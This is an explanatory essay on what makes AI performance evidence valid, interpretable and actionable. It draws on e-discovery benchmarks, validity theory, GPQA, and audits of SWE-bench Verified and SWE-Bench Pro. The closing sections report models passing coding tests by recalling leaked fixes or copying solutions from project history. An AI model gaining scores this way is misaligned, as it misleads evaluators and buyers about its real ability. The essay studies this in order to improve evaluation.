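# Validity, actionability and interpretability of evidence about AI performance: what each requirement means

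## What performance evidence is and what is asked of it

Performance evidence is any observation that someone offers to support a claim about how well an AI system does something. Developers publish it when they release a product, and buyers use it to choose between products. Governments rely on it too. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act builds benchmarks into several key provisions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. Each task or question in the set is called an item. Benchmark scores are the most common kind of performance evidence.

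### How a benchmark produces a number

In a simple benchmark of, say, 500 multiple-choice questions, a program sends each question to the AI system, compares the reply with a stored answer, and records 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. If 410 replies match, the average is 0.82, and the developer reports a score of 82%. Many benchmarks are more elaborate. When an item calls for an essay or working software, a stored answer may not be enough, so a person, a second AI model or an automatic test has to grade the reply. Some benchmarks also give harder items more weight in the average.

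Carro and colleagues collected the terms that researchers share for the parts of an evaluation. The task is the problem as the designers specified it, the test dataset is the collection of items, and the metric is the mathematical function that turns graded replies into a number. A baseline is a result to compare against, such as an older system's score. Without one, a score of 82% is hard to interpret, since blind guessing among four options already yields about 25%. Carro and colleagues also warn against confusing the metric with the quality it stands in for, such as correctness or fluency, because people who do so can no longer ask whether the metric was a good choice.

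A score also needs to be attributed to what was tested, which requires distinguishing the model from the system. The model is the trained network, a fixed set of numerical parameters that turns an input into an output. The system is what someone runs, which includes the model, its instructions and settings, any tools such as web search, and a limit on computation per item. The same model can score quite differently with a search tool and a generous limit than without them, so a careful evaluator reports the test conditions as well as the model's name and version. A customer who reaches the same model through a cheaper app with tighter limits is using a different system from the one that was tested.

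Benchmarks usually leave out the people who will work with the system. In a user study, researchers recruit participants, give them set tasks, and often compare those who have the system's help with those who don't. A field trial makes this comparison in a real workplace, on real work. Monitoring after release gathers errors, complaints and outcomes from ordinary use. Carro and colleagues distinguish capability evaluations, which test what a system can do, from impact evaluations, which treat the system's help as an intervention and measure its effect. For example, a benchmark might establish that a system answers 82% of a set of medical questions correctly, but a trial is needed to find out whether doctors who consult it make fewer mistakes. Trials cost more and take longer, and two trials in two hospitals are much harder to compare than two runs of the same benchmark.

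### The three requirements

Performance evidence is valid to the degree that it supports the particular claim someone bases on it or the use they make of it. It is interpretable to the degree that its intended reader can tell what it does and does not establish. It is actionable to the degree that it can improve a given person's decision.

Validity depends on the claim being made, so the same score can be valid evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. In AI research, "interpretability" more often means the study of a model's inner workings, but here it means how well a reader can understand a result.

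*Ethically Aligned Design* (2019) is an early document that covers all three requirements together. It is a book of principles and recommendations by a large group of volunteer experts, published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also writes technical standards. Principle 4, "Effectiveness", requires those who build or operate an AI system to provide evidence that it works and is fit for its purpose. Measurements have to be "both valid and accurate, as well as meaningful and actionable", and they have to come with practical guidance on how to interpret and respond to them.

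The match with the three requirements is close but not exact, because the principle doesn't define "meaningful" separately and the guidance serves both understanding and action. The recommendations are more concrete. Developers should make results easy for users, safety certifiers and regulators to obtain, and should report the margin of error when a measurement is based on a sample. Readers should allow for differences between deployments.

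The IEEE also sets a fairly high standard for "effective". It compares an effective tool to a weedkiller, which has to kill the weeds without harming other plants or the person spraying it. An AI tool that does its narrow task well but violates people's privacy would fail that standard.

There is no single canonical definition of the three requirements, and other lists cover similar ground in different words. Even within the IEEE's book, the chapter on law lists six features instead: meaningful metrics, sound methods, valid data, awareness and consensus, implementation, and transparency. That chapter treats "actionable" as part of what makes a metric meaningful, not as a separate requirement. Carro and colleagues name transparency, comparability and interpretability as the aims of their framework. Readers who see one of these words in an evaluation report should check what its writers meant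 by it.

### A worked case: document review in US courts

The law chapter's example comes from litigation. In the discovery stage of a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Lawyers used to find those documents by reading everything page by page, but from the 1990s email made this extremely slow and expensive. By 2008 companies were selling software that could do most of the sorting, but few lawyers used it. According to the IEEE, the main obstacle was that neither practitioners nor courts had a sound answer to whether it worked.

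The answer, when it came, took the form of two percentages:

- Recall = relevant documents found ÷ all relevant documents in the collection
- Precision = relevant documents found ÷ all documents the review picked out

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 relevant documents and a review finds 700 of them, so its recall is 70%. If the review also picked up 350 irrelevant documents, its precision is 700 out of 1,050, or 67%. The percentage of correct decisions would be of little use here, because if only 3 documents in 100 are relevant, software that rejects every document is right 97% of the time but finds none of the relevant ones.

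Researchers often combine precision and recall into one figure, F1, which is their harmonic mean: 2 ÷ (1/recall + 1/precision). In the example, F1 is 68%. F1 stays closer to the lower of the two figures, so high precision can't make up for very low recall.

Recall and precision made the evidence in the case interpretable. Lawyers already worry about how much of the relevant evidence a review missed and how much irrelevant material came with the rest, and they can follow both measures without understanding the software. F1 is useful for ranking systems but less informative to a lawyer, because quite different mixtures of missed evidence and irrelevant material can produce the same score.

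The numbers came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement laboratory. NIST runs the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an annual event where teams run search software on shared collections. TREC added a Legal Track in 2006. NIST's *Proceedings* (2006) list 33 sets of results for that track, from six research teams and one manual searcher. By 2009 there were fifteen teams, ten of them commercial.

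*Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2009) describes that year's main exercise. The organisers took 569,034 real emails, with attachments, from the collapsed energy company Enron, and wrote a mock complaint for securities fraud and seven requests for documents. For each request, a senior lawyer had the final say on what counted as relevant, and teams could question that lawyer for up to ten hours, or fourteen for one difficult request. The collection was too large to read in full, so the organisers sampled roughly 2,700 to 4,000 emails for each request, drawing on both the emails that teams had picked and those that no team had. Law students and professional reviewers, among others, judged whether the sampled emails were relevant. Teams could appeal to the senior lawyer against these judgments, and the organisers used the final judgments to estimate recall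 and precision for the whole collection.

Much of the scores' validity comes from this design. The claim was that software could help lawyers find relevant documents in a lawsuit, and the test involved nearly the same task, with real business email and a lawyer in charge.

It still lacked a comparison with the method that lawyers trusted. Grossman and Cormack (2011) made that comparison with the 2009 data in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*. They treated the reviewers' first judgments, before any appeals, as a sample of what a full human review would have produced. They then scored those judgments and the entries of two software-assisted teams, the University of Waterloo and the company H5, against the same final answers on five of the requests.

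| Request concerned | Recall, assisted | Recall, human | Precision, assisted | Precision, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Transactions under an accounting rule | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destruction of documents | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| Football and gambling | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
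| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The teams' own staff had read only 1.9% of the documents on average. The IEEE reports that the two systems "conclusively" outperformed human reviewers, which is fair for precision but too strong for recall. The difference in average recall was not statistically significant, and on two of the five requests the human reviewers found a larger share of the relevant documents. Recall matters most to the side hoping to receive the evidence. The data support the conclusion that assisted review missed no more than human review did, with far fewer false hits and a small fraction of the reading.

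The results support the claim for these two teams, which Grossman and Cormack say they chose from eleven as the most likely to beat human review. The results show that assisted review can do so, but not how well a typical product would do. Both teams' methods also relied heavily on skilled people, so the benchmark tested the software together with its operators.

The people involved were also connected to one another. Cormack belonged to the Waterloo team. Grossman was the senior lawyer who ruled on relevance for the request about destroying documents, the only request H5 entered. Hedin, one of the organisers, worked for H5, though he took no part in its entry. H5's chief executive, Nicolas Economou, chaired the committee behind the IEEE's law chapter, according to his byline in Bloomberg Law. The IEEE's showcase is therefore partly an account by interested parties. These connections do not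 show that the numbers are wrong, and NIST's use of a common procedure for all teams provides some protection.

A deeper doubt is whether the answer key is objective. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that the human reviewers had missed. They judged only 4% debatable and attributed the rest to carelessness or misreading the instructions. But 160 of the 211 came from the request on which Grossman had been the final authority. e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012) notes that other researchers concluded instead that relevance is inherently fuzzy. If they are right, a recall of 77% measures agreement with one lawyer. That seems less damaging here than elsewhere, because in a real lawsuit one senior lawyer is responsible for what the client hands over.

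This evidence soon came before a court. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al*, a sex discrimination suit with more than three million emails to search, Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved software-assisted review (Peck, 2012). This appears to have been the first such ruling by any court. He defined recall and precision in the opinion, citing Grossman and Cormack, and gave five reasons for his approval: the parties' agreement, the volume of documents, the method's superiority to the available alternatives, cost, and the openness of the defendant's proposed process.

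The third reason shows why the scores were actionable. The judge had to choose among methods that the parties could use, and the research compared those methods. Reading all three million documents was too expensive, at about $15 million by the defendant's estimate of $5 a document. Keyword search had a poor record. In a 1985 study that the opinion cites, searchers believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents when they had found 20%.

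Peck did not assume that the benchmark scores would carry over to the emails in this case. The defendant wanted to hand over only the 40,000 top-ranked documents, but Peck refused to fix a cutoff before anyone had seen the results. The plan he approved had lawyers check the software's choices over seven rounds of at least 500 documents each, then inspect a random sample of 2,399 documents it had rejected. Finding one highly important document among those rejected might mean retraining the software, while finding several that added nothing new might not matter. Recall does not reflect this difference because it counts every document equally. The IEEE calls this kind of local check single-system validation. It says that validation shows whether a system worked in a given instance, while a benchmark shows that a system can work in realistic conditions.

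It is hard to say how much the research influenced the court. Peck called the decision relatively easy because both sides had already accepted the method in principle and were disputing the details. He had argued for the method in a magazine article the previous October, and Grossman and Cormack thank him for comments on a draft of their paper. Peck also wrote that the ruling did not endorse any particular product or make the method compulsory. District Judge Carter upheld the opinion on 25 April 2012, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *US Judge Allows Use Of Computer Software For Assessing Relevancy* (2012) reports.

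## Validity belongs to a claim, not to a test

Judge Peck accepted the document-review research as support for the method in general, but not as proof that it would work on the defendant's emails. Specialists in educational and psychological testing have argued for roughly a century about when a score supports a claim.

The definition of validity with the most official standing comes from the joint testing standards of three American professional associations, in education research, psychology and educational measurement. The standards define validity as how well theory and evidence support "the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses of tests" (quoted in Shepard, 2016, *Evaluating test validity*). Under this definition, it makes little sense to call a test valid without saying what it is valid for.

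### A consistent test of the wrong thing

Validity is easy to confuse with accuracy and reliability. In AI research, accuracy usually means the share of items a system answers correctly. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. A score can be high and repeatable but still irrelevant to the claim someone bases on it.

Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, illustrates the point with hair length as a measure of intelligence. A tape measure will give nearly the same figure today and tomorrow, correct to within a few millimetres. The figure is excellent evidence of how long a person's hair is but no evidence of their intelligence, so the mistake is using it to support a claim about intelligence.

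If the right option were always the longest in a benchmark of 200 multiple-choice medical questions, a program that always picks the longest option would score 100% on every run. Its accuracy and reliability would be perfect, but the score wouldn't support the claim that the program knows any medicine.

### How the idea developed

Psychologists once commonly judged a test by its correlation with some outside result, called a criterion. That works when the criterion is what people care about. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of an employer who has workers manipulate blocks. The employer only needs the score to predict something useful, such as good work, and has no interest in the blocks themselves.

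The method does not work for anxiety or creativity, because no single outcome shows how anxious or creative someone is. Cronbach and Meehl called such qualities constructs, meaning attributes that researchers postulate to explain how people perform on a test. Both had served on an American Psychological Association committee that worked out, between 1950 and 1954, what testers should investigate before publishing a test. The committee recognised four kinds of validity: predictive, concurrent, content and construct, the last of which was its main innovation.

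Cronbach and Meehl argued that to support a claim about a construct, a researcher needs a theory that links it to other constructs and to things people can observe. They called this web of links a nomological network. In one of their examples, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but it doesn't establish that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might measure academic ambition instead.

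More evidence can separate the two explanations. Suppose that scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and that patients with anxiety disorders have the highest average score. Suppose too that scores are almost unrelated to social class and career aims, although they would probably be related to both if the test measured ambition. None of these results validates the anxiety interpretation on its own, but together they make it hard to find another interpretation that fits.

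A test's correlations with other measures can sometimes put rough limits on how much of the test reflects the construct. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other. Suppose a researcher defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a proposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success on laboratory puzzles that call for creativity, about 0.60² = 36% may reflect it. The share that reflects creativity would then lie between 36% and 84%. Cronbach and Meehl call the lower limit tentative, because the test and the puzzles might share something other than creativity.

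They also wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences," and later writers built on this point. People can draw many inferences from the same test, and some may be valid while others are not.

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, widened the idea by treating validity as a single overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support both the interpretation of scores and the actions people base on them. *How do I develop a psychological test or questionnaire?* summarises the six aspects he thought this judgement should cover: the content of the test, the thought processes behind the answers, the structure of the scores, how far the scores generalise, their relations to other measures, and the consequences of using them. Messick also named two basic ways a test can fail. It may be too narrow to cover the construct, or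 something irrelevant may influence the scores. A test of scientific reasoning could have both problems if it left out experimental design and rewarded a good memory for facts.

Including consequences was controversial. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that what a score means and whether to use it are incompatible concerns. Messick's scheme was also hard to carry out. Michael Kane, another specialist in educational measurement, complained in a comment on Borsboom (2006) that discussions of construct validity had combined every issue into one and so discouraged people from validating anything. The networks Cronbach and Meehl had in mind were also rare, because psychology had few theories precise enough to supply them.

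Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, observed that the literature gave testers much more guidance on how to collect evidence than on which evidence a particular case needed. He suggested treating validation as an argument. Whoever proposes to use a score writes down every inference between the raw answers and the final conclusion, along with the assumptions behind each one. The evaluator then checks whether the argument is complete and coherent and its assumptions are plausible.

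*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) adds that more ambitious claims need more support. Such claims also tend to be more useful, which helps explain why people are tempted to make them before they have that support.

### Claims about criteria and claims about constructs

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this tradition to AI. It defines five kinds of validity, each concerned with a different question about a claim. The table illustrates them with a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

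| Kind of validity | Question | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover everything the claim is about? | Do olympiad problems cover what "reasoning" includes? |
| Criterion | Do scores agree with or predict an accepted outside standard? | Do they predict results on other accepted tests of reasoning? |
| Construct | Do scores reflect the intended ability, all of it and nothing else? | Do they reflect reasoning, or a stock of memorised techniques? |
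| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Does the system also solve textbook problems in a different format? |
| Consequential | What happens when people interpret and use the scores? | Does the pursuit of olympiad results make researchers neglect other skills? |

Criterion validity is concurrent if the outside standard applies at the same time as the test, and predictive if the outcome comes later. Construct validity has three parts. Structural validity requires the pattern of scores to match the construct's supposed parts. Convergent validity requires scores to agree with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity requires them to differ from measures of other constructs, such as memory.

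Salaudeen and colleagues use the same example to compare the claim that the system can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook with the claim that it has reached the level of a human expert in mathematical reasoning. Success on textbook questions is a criterion, an outcome that anyone can observe directly, while mathematical reasoning is a construct.

A claim about a criterion needs less support because it can be checked fairly directly. An evaluator can give the system the textbook questions and count the right answers. When the test measures what the claim is about, Salaudeen and colleagues consider criterion and construct validity trivially satisfied. The evaluator mainly has to show that the items cover the relevant material and that the result holds in the setting where people will rely on it. If the test measures something else, such as olympiad problems, the evaluator also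 has to show that its scores predict success on the textbook questions. This requires a correlation but no theory, and the prediction can be useful even if nobody knows whether the system succeeds by reasoning or by recognising patterns.

A construct has no such final count. The evaluator needs all five kinds of validity, but first needs some agreement on what the construct's name means. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two people, one who takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that persuades one of them that a test measures aggressiveness may persuade the other that it doesn't. "Reasoning" seems at least as open to this problem. According to Salaudeen and colleagues, AI research has no explicit nomological network for constructs of this kind. If two reasoning benchmarks rank the same models differently, evaluators have no accepted theory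 to help them decide whether one benchmark is bad or reasoning is two abilities.

The line between the two kinds of claim is not always sharp, because a supposed criterion may be no better a measure than the test. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist whose ratings of rigidity serve as the standard for a drawing test. The psychiatrist gives a rather easygoing patient a high rating and, when asked why, says that the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. People who evaluate AI face a similar problem when they use human graders' opinions to judge a system's essays. Those opinions are the criterion if the claim is about whether graders like the essays, but they are one more imperfect measure if the claim is about the quality of the writing.

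### Kane's chain applied to GPQA

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions, aiming to make them too hard for outsiders to answer even with a search engine. Salaudeen and colleagues chose GPQA as their main example because developers draw large conclusions from it. For instance, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, it presented the model's GPQA score as a measure of graduate-level reasoning.

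Suppose a system answers 403 of the 448 questions correctly, a score of 90%, and a research laboratory is thinking of letting it check the work of doctoral students. In Kane's approach, the argument from the score to that decision has four premises:

1. Scoring: the grader marked the answers correctly.
2. Generalisation: the system would do about as well on other questions of the same kind.
3. Extrapolation: the score reflects performance beyond the test.
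4. Decision: that performance justifies what the laboratory plans to do.

The scoring premise is fairly safe here because grading multiple-choice answers takes no judgement, though the answer key has to be right. If it is, the score fully supports the modest claim that the system answered 403 of these questions correctly.

Few people care about those particular questions, so the argument has to generalise beyond them. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015) describes this step for school exams, where examiners want to know how a student would have done on other tasks that the exam might reasonably have included. For GPQA, these are other hard multiple-choice questions in the three sciences. Salaudeen and colleagues think it helps that experts wrote the questions and that experts outscored non-experts, which indicates that the questions require specialised knowledge.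 They also warn that the writers may have left out some topics and overweighted others. A careful evaluator would map the questions against the subfields of each science. The argument also fails if the system had seen the questions before. With those reservations, GPQA gives decent support to the claim that a system can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

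GPQA scores alone do not support claims that extrapolate beyond the test. Even a slightly broader claim, that the system can answer graduate-level science questions in general, covers questions with no options to choose from. A person or system can sometimes reach the right option by eliminating the others, which isn't possible when the question is open. Salaudeen and colleagues reviewed only the evidence in GPQA's own paper. They found no evidence there that scores predict later performance on specialised assessments, and no reported correlations with established exams. They suggest comparing the scores with results on real graduate exams. Other studies may fill some of these gaps.

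They do count the performance of human experts as support for criterion validity. This seems too generous when the claim is about an AI system. People who can answer such questions have usually spent years in training that also taught them to run experiments and notice suspicious data. A language model acquired its knowledge very differently, so a high score is weaker evidence that it has those other skills.

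The claim that the system reasons like a graduate is further out of reach, because it concerns a construct. Salaudeen and colleagues find problems with all three parts of construct validity:

- GPQA may not cover enough of what reasoning includes.
- GPQA's own paper does not compare the scores with other explicit tests of reasoning.
- It is unclear how far a high score reflects reasoning and how far it reflects specialist knowledge or memorisation.

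GPQA partly addressed the memorisation problem by testing people who had access to Google. If those people still fail, looking up facts is not enough. But the time limit may have made the questions harder for people without testing their reasoning any further, which weakens any comparison with an AI system. "Reasons like a graduate" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the system gets as many answers right as a graduate would, or that it reaches them in a similar way. A record of chosen options is evidence only about the number of right answers. Cronbach and Meehl recommend watching people take a test, because a low mark in mathematics means something different if the students were misreading the questions. A high mark also means something different if the system was recalling the answers.

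The decision premise would need separate support even if all of this went well. Kane insists that validating an interpretation does not validate a use, and that rejecting a use need not discredit the interpretation. The laboratory might decide that the system knows graduate-level science and still not let it check students' work, because a confident mistake could waste months. Shepard makes the same point about school readiness tests in *Evaluating Test Validity* (1993). A test may well predict which children will struggle in their first year, but a school that wants to hold those children back also needs evidence that waiting helps them. The laboratory would likewise need evidence that students' work has fewer errors when the system checks it.

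The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. Salaudeen and colleagues would accept less evidence for a system that solves puzzles in a game than for one that helps decide which patients doctors see first. They also note that a poorly chosen cutoff can lead to a wrong conclusion from a sound measurement. If the laboratory approves any system above 85%, someone has to show that 85% is high enough for the work in question.

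Simple arithmetic shows why the evaluator should concentrate on the weakest premise. Suppose a reader gives the four premises probabilities of 95%, 90%, 50% and 70%, each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The chance that the argument holds is then 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.70, or about 30%. Removing all doubt about the grading would raise this only to 31.5%, while removing all doubt about extrapolation would double it to 60%. These figures are invented, and Kane's method doesn't require numbers. A low result shows that the GPQA score does little to justify the laboratory's plan, but it doesn't show that the plan is bad, since other evidence might support it.

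### Does the ability have to exist?

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) rejects much of this development. It holds that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. A mercury thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because temperature exists and a rise in temperature makes the mercury expand. Validity in this sense doesn't depend on whether people interpret the reading sensibly or use it well, or on how strong the evidence for validity is.

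For Borsboom and colleagues, validity is again a property of the test, although always in relation to some attribute. A tape measure is still valid for hair length and not for intelligence. But while Kane's validity depends on whether people have good enough grounds for a claim, theirs depends on whether something is true of the test, which it may be even if nobody has good grounds to believe it. *Whose consensus is it anyway?* traces many of the field's conceptual problems to the use of "validity" for both.

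On the causal account, the claim that GPQA measures reasoning is true only if reasoning is an ability that language models have in different amounts, and those differences cause differences in their scores. But "reasoning" may be a loose name for many separate skills with no single ability behind them. No test could then measure reasoning, though tests might still measure the separate skills. Or the ability may exist but have little effect on the scores.

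Correlations with other tests would not show whether GPQA measures reasoning. Suppose larger models both remember more facts and reason better. Their GPQA scores would rise along with their scores on reasoning tests, even if memory alone produced the gains on GPQA. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want researchers to study how the attribute produces the score, rather than how the attribute relates to other attributes. An evaluator might, for example, rewrite the questions so that remembered facts no longer help, and see whether the scores fall.

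On Kane's account, some claims about reasoning need less evidence. The developer first has to say what "reasoning" means. If it only means success on a stated range of scientific problems, evidence that GPQA scores predict this success would be enough, without any study of what happens inside the model. In his comment on Borsboom, Kane accepts defining a term by a measurement procedure, as long as people don't slip in theoretical claims. A developer may therefore define "graduate-level reasoning" as a high GPQA score, but can't then expect customers to infer what the phrase ordinarily suggests, such as an ability to plan experiments.

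The main objection to Kane's view comes from Borsboom and Markus (2013), in *Truth and evidence in validity theory*. In the 18th century, chemists believed that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston, and they had strong evidence for their measurements of it, but phlogiston does not exist. If validity depends only on how well the evidence supports a claim, the chemists' interpretation of those measurements was valid, even though there was nothing to measure. Similarly, researchers might collect an impressive set of correlations as evidence of reasoning in language models, and later learn that the models lack that ability.

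A defender of Kane can accept this. Cronbach and Meehl had already written that researchers adopt a construct and never demonstrate that it is correct. The chemists had good grounds for their claim until later evidence removed them. This reply is coherent, but it implies that a valid interpretation can be false. Many people who read that a benchmark is valid would probably assume it cannot.

Kane replied that the causal interpretation is legitimate but is only one of several, and often not the best. Researchers can explain how an attribute produces test scores only once they have a developed theory of it, so he placed that explanation among the last steps of a research programme. Fitting a statistical model to the answers and naming the result "intelligence" is no substitute for such a theory. Borsboom had argued that construct validity must be misconceived, since physicists are not still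 trying to work out whether metre sticks really measure length. Kane answered that length was once defined by a procedure, with a metal bar in Paris as the standard metre, and that this definition is still adequate for many purposes.

The causal definition allows a test to be valid yet useless for measuring, as Newton points out in *The importance of ideas*, because the attribute might affect the score only slightly, amid a great deal of noise. Newton adds that Borsboom and colleagues are quite happy with this conclusion. They can accept it because they treat validity as one of several qualities of a good test, but under their definition, calling a benchmark "valid" is only a weak recommendation to anyone choosing one.

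Kane's account is more useful for most decisions about AI systems. A buyer needs a well-founded prediction of how a system will perform, which does not require a theory of machine reasoning. But a developer who says that a model reasons, meaning that reasoning produces its answers, is making a causal claim. Kane holds that more ambitious claims need more support, so even on his account the developer needs much the same evidence that Borsboom and colleagues ask for, and a GPQA score alone does not provide it.

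## Faulty grading, leaked questions and systems that recognise a test

Software is harder to mark than GPQA's multiple-choice questions because programmers can fix the same bug in many ways. Even a correctly marked answer is poor evidence of ability if the system had already seen the solution. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024, had both problems. It was the usual measure of AI coding ability until OpenAI itself stopped using it in February 2026.

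### How a project's tests grade a patch

Open-source software projects publish their code and discussions, often on the website GitHub. Users report bugs there in posts called issues. A developer who fixes a bug proposes a set of changes to the code, called a patch, and usually adds tests, which are short programs that run the code and check the result.

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, reuses this material. Each item comes from an issue that developers had already fixed in one of 12 projects in the programming language Python. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, the AI system gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own patch without seeing the tests. The grader then runs two sets of tests on the patched code:

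- tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, which should show whether the patch solves the problem
- tests that passed both before and after, which show whether the patch has broken something else

A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both sets.

Grading a fix with the developers' own tests is quick and needs no human judge, and the tasks are real. But the developers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, and other fixes may be just as good. In one item from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, a user had reported that a function offered a setting called "copy" but ignored it. The test required the function to display a warning that the setting was obsolete, in the exact words the developers had chosen while discussing their fix. The user's report didn't mention a warning, so a system that had read only the report had almost no chance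 of passing.

OpenAI recruited 93 software developers to look for faults like this in 1,699 SWE-bench items. Three people rated each item, and OpenAI discarded any item in which even one of them saw a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the items. OpenAI chose 500 of the rest and published them on 13 August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Its model GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the old one. Part of the rise came from a larger share of easy items, but scores also rose among items of similar difficulty, as one would expect if many of the discarded items had been impossible.

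### Narrow tests and wide tests

The screening missed many faulty items. By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 items that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, reports serious faults in 59.4% of these items.

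In 35.5% of the audited items, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required a detail the issue hadn't specified. In one item from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, the task was to add a feature that reads a certain kind of annotation. The developers' own fix happened to include a new function named "get_annotation", and the tests load that function by name, so they crash on a patch that does the same job under another name.

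In another 18.8% of the audited items, the tests were too wide, because they checked for behaviour that wasn't in the task description. For example, the developers of sympy, an algebra library, fixed three issues in a single patch and wrote tests for all three. The task description includes only one of those issues, so models often fixed it and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

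Narrow and wide tests both reject good patches, so both make a system look worse than it is. The term "wide" does not mean that the test lets more patches through.

The 59.4% is a share of the 138 audited items. It amounts to 82 items, or 16.4% of the 500 in the whole benchmark. The engineers also looked only at items that o3 had trouble with, so the audit was a poor way to find items with tests so lax that a bad patch passes. o3 would usually have passed those items, and they would not have been among the 138.

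If all 82 faulty items were impossible, no system could score above 83.6%, and a score of 80.9% would be close to the maximum. But some systems were passing items that should have been almost impossible, and OpenAI concluded that they had seen the answers before. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, once described the error rate in SWE-bench Verified as relatively low, but it now labels its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, "Flawed".

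### Leaked answers

Contamination occurs when the data a model was trained on includes benchmark items or their answers. It is hard to avoid with SWE-bench, because developers train coding models on public code, and the benchmark's projects, fixes and release notes are all public. OpenAI had already warned in 2024 that large models had probably seen some of the tasks.

The first clear sign came when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one item from Django, a framework for building websites, the tests require a new parameter called "edit_only" that the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 filled in this detail from the project's later history. Its written reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

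OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question three models from different companies over as many as 15 turns per item, to see what they could remember. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a fragment of the issue. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only an item's identification number, produced details of both the issue and the fix. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have given them away, OpenAI used a further model to check for that and reviewed the strongest cases by hand. The exercise shows that all three models had seen some of the items, but not how many points each gained as a result.

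OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place.

### The replacement fails too

The company Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro from longer and harder tasks. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, also adopted it. The center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the public set has 731 items in four programming languages, compared with 500 in Python alone. OpenAI tested what models remembered of the tasks and found fewer and milder leaks, and no model could recite a complete fix.

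The best score on the public items rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI carried out another audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious items. AI agents then inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 items broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious item separately, and their judgements put the total at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the items were broken and withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026.

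The gap between 200 and 249 gives some idea of how much the label "broken" depends on who is judging. The estimate could also be low, since nobody reviewed the 445 items that passed the filter as closely.

This audit did find lax tests, which check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers named them as the main problem in 9.4% of the public items, and the agents did so in 4.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history.

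The top-scoring system must have passed many broken items. It scored 80.3%, or 587 of 731 items. If 200 items are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of its passes were on broken items. If 249 are broken, as the engineers counted, the minimum is 105. By that count, lax tests were the main problem in only about 69 items, so they probably explain some of the 105 passes but not all. In the other cases, the system met a requirement that the task had left out or described wrongly, which it could have done by luck, by studying the surrounding code, or from memory.

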